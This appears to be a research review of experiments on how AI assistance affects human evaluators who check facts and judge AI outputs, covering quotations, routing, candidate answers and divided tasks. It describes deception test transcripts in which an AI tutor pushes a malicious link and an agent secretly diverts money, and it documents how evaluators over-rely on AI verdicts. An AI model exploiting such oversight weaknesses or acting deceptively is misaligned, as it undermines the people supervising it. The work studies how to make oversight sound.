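The evaluators judged whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the evaluator checks the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", where "these elements" means phosphorus and nitrogen. Evaluators could also search the web themselves.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from demonstrations by skilled fact-checkers. It worked in five steps:

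1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for material that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected quotations from the results, and a program checked that they were word for word.
4. It explained what the quotations implied about each claim.
5. It rated each claim and then the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim in it was.

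To check a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the assistant quoted one page listing an adult's daily need as 40 mg and another listing 58.8 mg per 100 grams of strawberries. A person can judge the sentence from these two quotations without the assistant's explanation or verdict.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting mistakes, and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. This confidence matched the assistant's accuracy fairly well.

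One group of evaluators worked without help. Of the nine assisted groups, one saw only the search results and another saw the search results with the selected quotations. Six saw various combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last group saw a simple debate, with two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people. All the assisted groups saw a warning that the information could be misleading.

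### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Across all the sentences, the AI assistant's own verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried routing, in which people judged those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. The result was

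$$87.7\% + \frac{280}{1918}\,(71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 89.3\%.$$

People added 1.6 points of accuracy while judging only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences may be smaller. A range of other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain is unlikely to have come only from a lucky choice of cut-off.

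Routing cannot correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and that people never saw about 125 of them. Checking whether runs agree is also a poor way to detect a model's consistent errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

Routing also changes which kind of help is useful. Copying an AI helps people only where it is more accurate than they are. Across all the sentences, the AI was about 13 points more accurate than an individual evaluator, so copying it a third of the time would raise the evaluator's accuracy by about 4 points. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was about 7 points less accurate than an individual, so the same amount of copying would lower accuracy by about 2 points. A display that encourages copying could therefore improve accuracy in a test on all the sentences but reduce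 it on the uncertain ones that people receive.

### Quotations and verdicts

The main comparison covers those 280 sentences. The table gives the average accuracy of individual evaluators, not of majority votes.

| What evaluators saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
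| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

One chart caption in the paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row.

Search results with quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. People who received them never saw the AI's verdict. They did better than unassisted people on sentences where that verdict was right, and no worse on sentences where it was wrong.

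People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they over-relied on it and did much worse than people with no help. They still resisted some of the wrong verdicts, scoring about 45% on the AI's errors. If they had copied the AI on a random half of the sentences, they would have scored about 31% where it was wrong and 86% where it was right.

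Showing people a verdict and a confidence score, without any reasoning, also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The two results are so close that they give little reason to think a verdict alone is safe.

The quotations probably helped because the assistant had picked out the relevant lines. Extra time does not explain the benefit. Every form of help made people slower, but those with only the search results took the longest and became no more accurate.

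The debate neither helped nor hurt, but this was a weak test of debate. The model had no training in arguing for both sides, and neither side answered the other. The debate display also had twice as much text as the next longest display, so many people may have ignored it.

The evidence that quotations helped is weaker than the evidence that the reasoning and verdict did harm ($p < 0.001$). The improvement from quotations had a $p$-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had an effect, at least one comparison would still look this convincing roughly one time in five. Quotations also did not significantly outperform the full output in overall accuracy. They did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, but a loss of about 5 points would also fit the data.

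Paying people more for accuracy did not eliminate their over-reliance on the AI. In a separate test, evaluators could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgments were correct. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from 61% to 67%. But people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted people offered the same bonus, so the over-reliance was probably not just due to a lack of effort.

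### Explanations that save time

An older experiment with a weaker model found a similar pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to make them as deceptive as possible. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), or both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

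| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were right 73% of the time with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They needed about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than they would have by guessing. ChatGPT's explanations were right for 78% of the claims, so a person who always agreed with them would have scored higher than either group.

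People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

Explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they also reduced accuracy when the single explanation was right. ChatGPT could usually write something in support of a false claim. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins. The supporting explanation attributed this ranking to Wikipedia, although Wikipedia ranked him fifth.

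Giving people the passages as well as the explanation did not clearly help. People given both took slightly longer than people given only the passages, so they evidently read the passages, but they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. With 16 people in each group, this result is too imprecise to show that the explanation made the passages less helpful, but it fits the later finding that people who see good quotations can still follow a bad verdict.

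Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about explanations. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could open two pieces of evidence with one click, and then chose whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. Two of the three groups also got a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

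People used a wrong verdict 36% of the time without a written explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences could easily be due to chance, so explanations did not measurably increase over-reliance when the evidence was easy to access. However, they did make people check less, with 55–57% of those given an explanation opening every piece of evidence, compared with 83% of those without one.

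This does not contradict the harm that Jain and colleagues found. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw a verdict, so the study cannot show whether people would have made fewer mistakes judging the claims from the evidence alone. Participants could also ask for more research without penalty, whereas a working evaluator usually has to decide.

Evidence can also mislead people. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a text was reliable. An assistant could also choose genuine quotations that support a false conclusion, as debaters do when they quote a line out of context, although none of the assistants in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. Evaluators who see only the quotations are protected from a bad verdict, but they still depend on the AI to choose what they read.

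### Practised evaluators

Next, Jain and colleagues combined the two methods that had worked. They collected enough judgments from people shown quotations to take a majority vote on each of the 280 uncertain sentences. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Replacing the AI's verdicts on those sentences with these votes made people and AI together clearly more accurate than either alone. Accuracy across the whole set rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the uncertain sentences went to unassisted people and 87.7% for the AI alone.

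The quotations probably don't account for all of the extra two points. The unassisted votes came from the first experiment, when the task was new to people, while the votes with quotations came from a later one that was open to everyone who had already taken part.

In a final round of experiments with the same pool of evaluators, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Routing to these more practised people gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations. Practice could therefore account for at least half of the earlier two-point gain. The final round also had fewer votes per sentence, which probably lowered its accuracy.

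The full output with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% ($p = 0.004$). Evaluators copying the AI would explain this drop. The AI was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Because the evaluators had improved, each time they copied it instead of judging for themselves, they lost about twice as much expected accuracy as before. The full output without a confidence score made no clear difference.

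It is unclear why people improved. Some had practised on other fact-checking tasks, and weaker evaluators may have stopped taking part. The experiments also don't show whether people learned anything from working with the assistant or would have learned more without it.

Other research suggests that AI can help people check claims without teaching them to do it on their own. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, ran a fact-checking experiment with 961 people. One version of their assistant guided people through the evidence, and another gave them a verdict with supporting evidence. Both produced large immediate gains in accuracy. Ten days later, people judged new claims without the assistant. Those who had used it did no better than people who had only read unrelated news, while people who had searched for evidence themselves kept a large advantage. The researchers added the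 self-search group in a second phase, so its members may have differed from the others.

A smaller study suggests the same. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real or fake. They were 21% more accurate on average while discussing the items with an AI. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the AI had fallen by 15.3%. Churina and colleagues note that only 67 of the 105 people recruited finished the study, so dropouts may have affected the result.

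Routing sends people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable, where their own skill matters most. If evaluators do learn less when an AI does the checking, they may be less able to judge those sentences. An organisation could have them do some checks without the AI to maintain their skill, even if those checks take longer.

### When people ignore a confident AI

Evaluators can also lose accuracy by following the AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people in the United States each check 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, but no quotations or reasoning. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements given a 70% estimate were true. Participants could search the web, earned money for correct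 answers, and saw the correct answer after each statement.

If $x$ is the AI's estimate, someone who always follows the AI is right with probability

$$\max(x,\, 1-x).$$

When the AI was unsure, people did better than they would have by following it. At an estimate of 50%, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so people were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

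People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%, which is sensible if its estimates are reliable. The reduced effort seems to have done little harm. The effect was largest for statements the AI considered probably false, where the chance that people's own information pointed to the right answer fell by about 3 percentage points. The bigger problem was that people still overruled the AI too often.

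They did so mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found or already believed. When they reported that a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Using a statistical model, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to undervalue the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. These figures are approximate because the model assumes that everyone combines their own information with the AI's in the same way.

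Experts may go wrong for a different reason. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring, describes a related experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The radiologists weighed their own readings of X-rays sensibly but gave the AI too little weight. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet seeing its assessments did not improve their average accuracy.

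#### Too much trust and too little

People can both over-rely on an AI and respond to it too weakly, because the two findings use different standards. Suppose an AI is 95% confident about each of 1,000 statements and is wrong on 50 of them. Someone who always follows it is right 950 times and catches none of its errors. If unassisted people would have judged 30 of those 50 statements correctly, this person has over-relied on the AI 30 times by the standard of Jain and colleagues. But the same person has used the AI well by the standard of Agarwal and colleagues, unless something other than the AI's estimate could have shown which statements it had wrong.

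Both problems also appear in the first study's results. Evaluators followed the AI too often when it was wrong and not often enough when it was right. Even when they saw its full reasoning and verdict, they were wrong on about 14% of the uncertain sentences it had judged correctly. Trusting the AI more or less across the board would fix one problem and make the other worse, so evaluators need something that helps them tell when it is right. Quotations can do this, but a bare probability gives people nothing to examine.

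The economists' standard suits an AI whose reliability is already known. The economists had checked the AI's estimates against thousands of reference answers, which people supervising a new system may be unable to do.

#### What the AI's estimate adds after routing

Both studies support having people judge the cases on which the AI is unsure. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether showing people the AI's estimate helps in those cases.

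| | People don't see the AI's estimate | People see it |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every statement | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| AI decides the statements it is confident about | 74.7% | 74.9% |

The estimate added 3.4 points when people judged everything. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, the estimate added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. This is not surprising, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. It also matches the finding that a verdict with a confidence score did not improve accuracy on Gemini's uncertain sentences. Quotations might have added more, but the economists did not test them.

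Routing is also becoming less valuable on this task. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right 86.4% of the time on its own. They did not recruit new participants, and assumed that people would respond to an estimate from the new model as they had to the same estimate from the old one. On that assumption, the best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and would improve on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people judged every statement while seeing the new estimates, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than the AI's own.

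Even those 0.4 points are uncertain, because some of the AI's apparent errors are not errors. The researchers examined 20 of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol had supposedly got wrong and found that the reference answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them.

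## Candidate answers and divided tasks

People can easily copy a single AI verdict, but two other forms of help leave them more to decide. With candidate answers, the AI suggests several likely answers, each with a reason, and the person picks one or gives a different answer. With divided tasks, the AI splits the job into smaller questions and leaves those where its confidence is low to the person.

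In a hypothetical example, someone has to find out who was mayor of the host city during the 1976 Winter Olympics. Denver won the right to host the Games but withdrew, and Innsbruck held them instead. With candidate answers, the person might see these two:

- Alois Lugger, because Innsbruck hosted the Games and he was its mayor
- Bill McNichols, because Denver won the bid and he was its mayor

With the list, the person only has to check which city held the Games, which is quicker than finding the answer without it. But if both candidates were Denver politicians, someone who trusted the list would never think of Innsbruck.

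With divided tasks, the same question goes through five steps:

1. The AI splits it into two subtasks: which city hosted the Games, and who was its mayor in 1976.
2. It answers both and estimates its confidence, say 97% for the city and 55% for the mayor.
3. It fills in the answer it is confident about and asks the person for the other.
4. The person looks up the mayor, and can also correct the city.
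5. The AI combines the answers into a final one.

This directs the person's effort to the part where the AI is weakest. However, if the AI confidently filled in the wrong city, Denver, the final answer would be wrong even if the person looked up Denver's mayor correctly.

### Two candidates for hard questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Their questions came from nine sources, including web-search questions, the QuALITY stories, graduate-level science and three sets of transcripts in which an AI may be deceiving or secretly working against its user. They dropped one source from the main analysis because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. On the 952 test questions from the other eight, the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 49.9% and the model on 68.9%.

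The researchers gave people help only with the questions on which the model was least confident. The test set contained 122 of these. Individuals answered 28.4% of them correctly without help and 38.3% with two candidate answers. The model alone answered 37.7% correctly, less than one question behind the assisted individuals. Majority votes improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, a gain of four questions.

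The gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions. The model answered 46 of the 122 questions correctly, and those 46 account for about two-thirds of the ten-point improvement. People took one of its suggestions 77% of the time on those questions and 61% on the 76 it got wrong. On those 76 questions, people who took a suggestion were right 22% of the time, and people who gave a different answer were right 29% of the time. People who rejected the suggestions may have known more to begin with, so this difference does not measure the harm done by following suggestions.

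Xu and colleagues also read through the questions where candidate answers had helped or failed, this time drawing on all 191 low-confidence questions. Candidates helped most when they were easy to check, as when people could use one to know what to look for in a long story. On 24 questions, a correct candidate changed the majority's answer from wrong to right. On 20 others, the majority gave a wrong answer even though the right one was on the screen. On another 15, both candidates were wrong and so was the assisted majority, although the unassisted majority had been right. Eight of those 15 were web-search questions, whose answers people could have looked up themselves.

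Lists of candidates have worked better for labelling images. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested them with 450 people on three labelling tasks. Fixed-length lists mostly raised accuracy, and lists that grew longer when the AI was less certain did better still. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) found that people were more accurate with shorter lists unless the images were too easy. A short list helps here because it rules out most of the wrong labels, whereas a list of both answers to a yes-or-no question rules out nothing.

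Even with images, people are not good at telling when to distrust the list of candidate labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a large experiment in which some people could choose a label not on the list. They found the right label when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when it was on the list.

### How dividing a task can lose the question

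In the same study, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and left a fifth of them to people. The table shows how many of the 122 low-confidence questions each method got right, with human answers decided by majority vote.

| Source | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Two candidates | Divided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
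| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

Dividing tasks helped with web searches, stories and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the gain was only two to four questions on each. The web-search result is the best evidence for the method. Those questions often depend on several linked facts, as in the Olympic example, and the AI left nearly half of the subtasks to people, who could look up each fact separately. With the stories, the AI left people only 0.5% of the subtasks and the final score was the same as the AI's own, so people probably added little.

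According to the paper's introduction, both methods improved human accuracy on the low-confidence questions. With divided tasks, however, accuracy improved only for some sources, and the total fell from 43 to 36.

Most of that fall came from the deception sets, where people had to decide whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor chats about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this task into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself with high confidence. The subtasks in both cases covered the subject of the conversation, but none was to decide whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

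A score of 0 out of 17 is still strange for a yes-or-no question, since coin flips would get about half right. Even a system that called every transcript harmless would be right about the harmless ones, which made up about a third of the full sets. Perhaps all 17 transcripts were deceptive, or perhaps some of the combined answers were about gardening and contained no verdict. It is unclear from the paper which explanation is right. The same model got 14 of the 17 right when asked directly, so the result reflects this particular way of dividing the task. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour fits its stated goal.

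The method failed on graduate-level science for a related reason. People could help only with the subtasks the AI had listed. On some questions, the AI was at least 90% confident in every subtask and asked people for no help, yet the final answer was wrong. On some logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but never listed solving the puzzle as a subtask.

### A larger test on safety tasks

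Shi and colleagues adapted both methods for a much larger study of 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the dataset, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, decided whether a household robot should refuse a task, chose the chatbot reply that a user had preferred, or answered factual and cultural questions. The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgments. Each item received three judgments without help and three with each method, and the researchers scored the most common answer in each set of three.

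The researchers also tried to fix some of the earlier problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three candidates, which people saw in random order with no sign of which one it favoured. Gemini 3 Flash divided the tasks and had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Divided tasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, without → with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
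| Catch rate, without → with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Correct answers gained where the model was right | about 190 | about 290 |
| Correct answers lost where the model was wrong | about 220 | about 210 |

The last two rows are derived from the published percentages. Both methods brought people's answers closer to the model's, and overall accuracy changed little because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

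The table cannot show which method is better, because each used a different model. The comparison with unassisted people is also only observational. But the catch rate fell by a similar amount with both methods, and it still falls when each dataset has equal weight, so the drop does not come only from the largest dataset.

Some of the lost corrections may not have been real corrections. In both this study and the earlier one, the label for one set of agent transcripts seems to record whether the agent's hidden task succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed could count as harmless. Shi and colleagues found that one transcript, on which people had apparently trusted a wrong AI verdict, did contain the data theft the AI had described. But that set has only 106 items, so any mislabeling there can explain little of the fall.

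On the robot tasks, the shift towards the model made people less likely to refuse unsafe plans. When a detailed plan was unsafe, people correctly refused it 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided tasks. People with candidate answers therefore approved unsafe plans nearly twice as often as people without help, although they were also better at accepting safe ones. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 21 and 43 in the assisted groups, so a few unusually strict people could have affected the comparison.

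### Large gains and a large loss

Results also differed widely between datasets. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions about bias, which drew on laws and medical sources to test when groups of people should be treated differently. On the half of these questions set aside for testing, people scored 37.9% unassisted, 69.0% with candidate answers and 72.4% with divided tasks. The models alone scored 84.5% and 72.4%, respectively. Help is useful to people who know much less than the AI, but here copying the AI's answers would have worked at least as well.

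Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on 300 factual questions. The questions came from a benchmark designed for models that can search the web, but the assistants could not search. Sonnet had to suggest answers from memory, and people seem to have picked from its suggestions instead of looking further. With search, Sonnet alone answered 81.2% of the test questions correctly. The loss is therefore evidence against showing people guesses from an assistant that lacks the necessary tools, but little evidence about candidates from a better-equipped one. Without these 300 questions, candidate answers would have raised overall accuracy by about a point.

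The assistants' lack of search also makes the catch rates for factual and cultural questions harder to interpret. For those questions, the researchers measured catches against the errors of models that could search, but people had seen advice from assistants that couldn't.

### Why people missed the right alternative

Showing people several candidates rarely helped them notice when the AI's top candidate was wrong. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right. Among people who chose from the list, only 11% picked the right candidate when judging deception, and 16% when choosing between chatbot replies. These were hard items, so even unassisted people would have got many of them wrong. Still, people chose the AI's top candidate most of the time, even though they didn't know which one it was.

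The written reasons may have revealed which answer Sonnet favored. In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic. The assistant picked the one that would be true of a man, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. The reference answer is "deceptive", and all three unassisted people agreed. Sonnet's reason for "not deceptive" was that the assistant "correctly states" that it lacks the information, while its reason for "deceptive" began with "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw these reasons wrongly chose "not deceptive".

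An AI that favours one answer may write a weak case for the others, even when it has to present them all. Candidate answers might work better if a separate model argued for each one, as in a debate, but neither study tested this.

Divided tasks had a different problem. They often left people no subtasks to fill in. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The method was supposed to use people's own knowledge, but they were mostly reviewing the AI's answers.

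The subtasks could also steer people towards the AI's conclusion. In one case, a user worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art, and people had to choose which of two replies the user had preferred. Most of the subtasks presented Gemini's own preference as analysis. For example, Gemini asked which reply validated the concern with more empathy and detail, and filled in reply B with 100% confidence. It also noted that the replies shared some template text, but didn't use this when it filled in B as the better reply overall. All three assisted people chose B, but all three unassisted people correctly chose A.

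Dividing a task can also hide a correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other people. Gemini's answer was right, but people saw only the subtasks. The three assisted people each started from a different filled-in fact and named a different wrong director. One of the three unassisted people found the right director.

### Why routing gained so little

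People might not need AI help if a router could send each item to whichever source, person or model, would be right. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items and that unassisted people were right on another 12.7%, so an ideal router would reach 78.0%. Some of that 12.7% must be luck, but people seem to have knowledge that a second model lacks. On the test items, an ideal router choosing between Sonnet and people would reach 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

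Real routers gained almost none of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they used test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. On all the test items combined, the best router paired with Sonnet reached 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, while an ideal router would have reached 77.8%. That study had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small gain.

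The earlier study's data show what went wrong. People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions, but the router sent only nine of them to people. The AI's average confidence depended on who got the question right:

| Who was right | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 81% |
| Only the AI | 77% |
| Only people | 65% |
| Neither | 52% |

The AI was least confident on questions that people couldn't answer either. Sending these questions to people wastes much of their effort and misses many other questions where they could have corrected the AI. Even the best cut-off, chosen using the test answers, would have gained only 0.6 points. On the deception sets, the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence didn't help identify wrong answers.

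Routing worked in fact-checking because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, but this is not always the case. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet's five attempts did not nearly all agree. People settled more of the disagreements correctly than Sonnet did on cultural questions (33 against 17) but fewer on reasoning puzzles (11 against 17). On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so one router failed to use 39 correct human answers. A router trained for Gemini never sent questions to people, so it missed all 418 on which they could have corrected Gemini.

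Better calibration alone cannot guarantee a solution. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no questions on which every judge is perfectly calibrated. It proves that any fixed rule for combining the judges' stated probabilities will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate judge. The only exceptions are rules that essentially always follow the same judge, though they may defer to another judge who is completely certain.

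In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI judge the same 1,000 items, and the AI is 80% confident about every one.

| | Person's confidence | Person right | AI right | More confident judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items | 90% | 450 | 500 | Person |
| Other 500 items | 65% | 325 | 300 | AI |
| Total | – | 775 | 800 | – |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated, but a router that uses the more confident judge's answer gets $450 + 300 = 750$ right, fewer than either judge would alone. The person's 90% confidence is accurate, but it doesn't show that the AI is always right on those items. Finding that out requires data on how the two judges' errors coincide. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that confidence-based routing will usually fail.

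Shi and colleagues trained a router on such data, using 794 questions and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The router sent 95.8% of the test questions to people and did not consistently beat the better source. They also gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules, drawn from the earlier study, about what people and the AI each do better. In that study, people had noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI had noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. Routing by these rules did no better overall than GPT-5.4-mini's own answers, so patterns found on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

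Routing items to assisted people did not help either. The router already took the AI's answer on 60–70% of items, which removed most of the benefit of people agreeing with the AI when it was right, but some of the harm remained. On the items Sonnet got wrong, routing to people with candidate answers was 7.2 points less accurate than routing to unassisted people. For divided tasks and Gemini, the difference was 1.7 points and could be due to chance.

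## Why evaluators become surer than they should be

Organisations can use people's stated confidence to decide which judgments to recheck. This works only if people are less confident when they are wrong. AI help can weaken this link between confidence and accuracy even while it makes people more accurate.

In an invented example, an evaluator judges 100 answers alone and another 100 with an assistant.

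| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments at 60% confidence | 50, of which 30 right | – |
| Judgments at 80% confidence | 50, of which 40 right | – |
| Judgments at 90% confidence | – | 100, of which 72 right |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.234 |

A supervisor has time to recheck 50 judgments from each set. In the first set, the supervisor rechecks the 50 less confident judgments and finds 20 of the 30 mistakes, so 10 remain. In the second set, every judgment has the same confidence, so the supervisor has to pick 50 at random. That finds about 14 of the 28 mistakes and leaves about 14. The evaluator was slightly more accurate with the assistant, but more mistakes remained after the recheck.

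Real evaluators have shown similar changes. People grew surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, and a faster display of an agent's work raised people's confidence much more clearly than their accuracy.

### An available answer displaces "I don't know"

An evaluator who can't tell whether an answer is right should usually pass it to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

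In the first two experiments, people who could ask the AI for advice declined to answer 6% and 3% of the questions, compared with 36% and 44% among those without it. The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, unpaid: without → with AI | Declined, paid: without → with AI | Correct, unpaid: without → with AI | Correct, paid: without → with AI |
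|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 33% → 17% |
| Third | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% | 28% → 11% | 27% → 16% |
| Fourth | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% | 27% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the fourth and last experiment (the paper gives the first two the same number), participants saw the advice without asking for it, and the effect was about the same. Only the second experiment measured confidence. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although those with the AI gave far fewer correct answers.

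Extra guesses cannot explain the fall in correct answers, because someone who guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer would not have been correct either way. Some people must therefore have accepted the AI's wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked for advice less often and were more accurate when they had access to it. In the third experiment, where participants saw a reminder of the payment rule before every question, those who were paid also declined to answer more often. Under that rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. But paid participants with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got most of them wrong. The published averages imply that they lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for paid participants without the AI.

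The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these experiments do not show how much an ordinary assistant lowers accuracy. Three newer models they tried all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. It makes sense to decline fewer questions and be more confident when an adviser is usually right. Nobody has yet tested whether people would decline as rarely with such an adviser as they did in these experiments.

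Judging an answer also differs from answering a question, because the evaluator already has an answer to look at. The closest parallel to the film experiments is an evaluator who sees an assistant's verdict on a case they would otherwise have passed to an expert. The experiments suggest that the verdict could lead the evaluator to decide the case without any new reason to think the verdict is right. The effect may be weaker when evaluators see arguments for both answers. In the two-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues, people declined to answer about equally often whether or not they had read such arguments.

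### Activity passes for checking

People can also become confident because they have done some checking, even if their checks could not have exposed the mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote short Python functions. Of each person's six tasks, two had correct code, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

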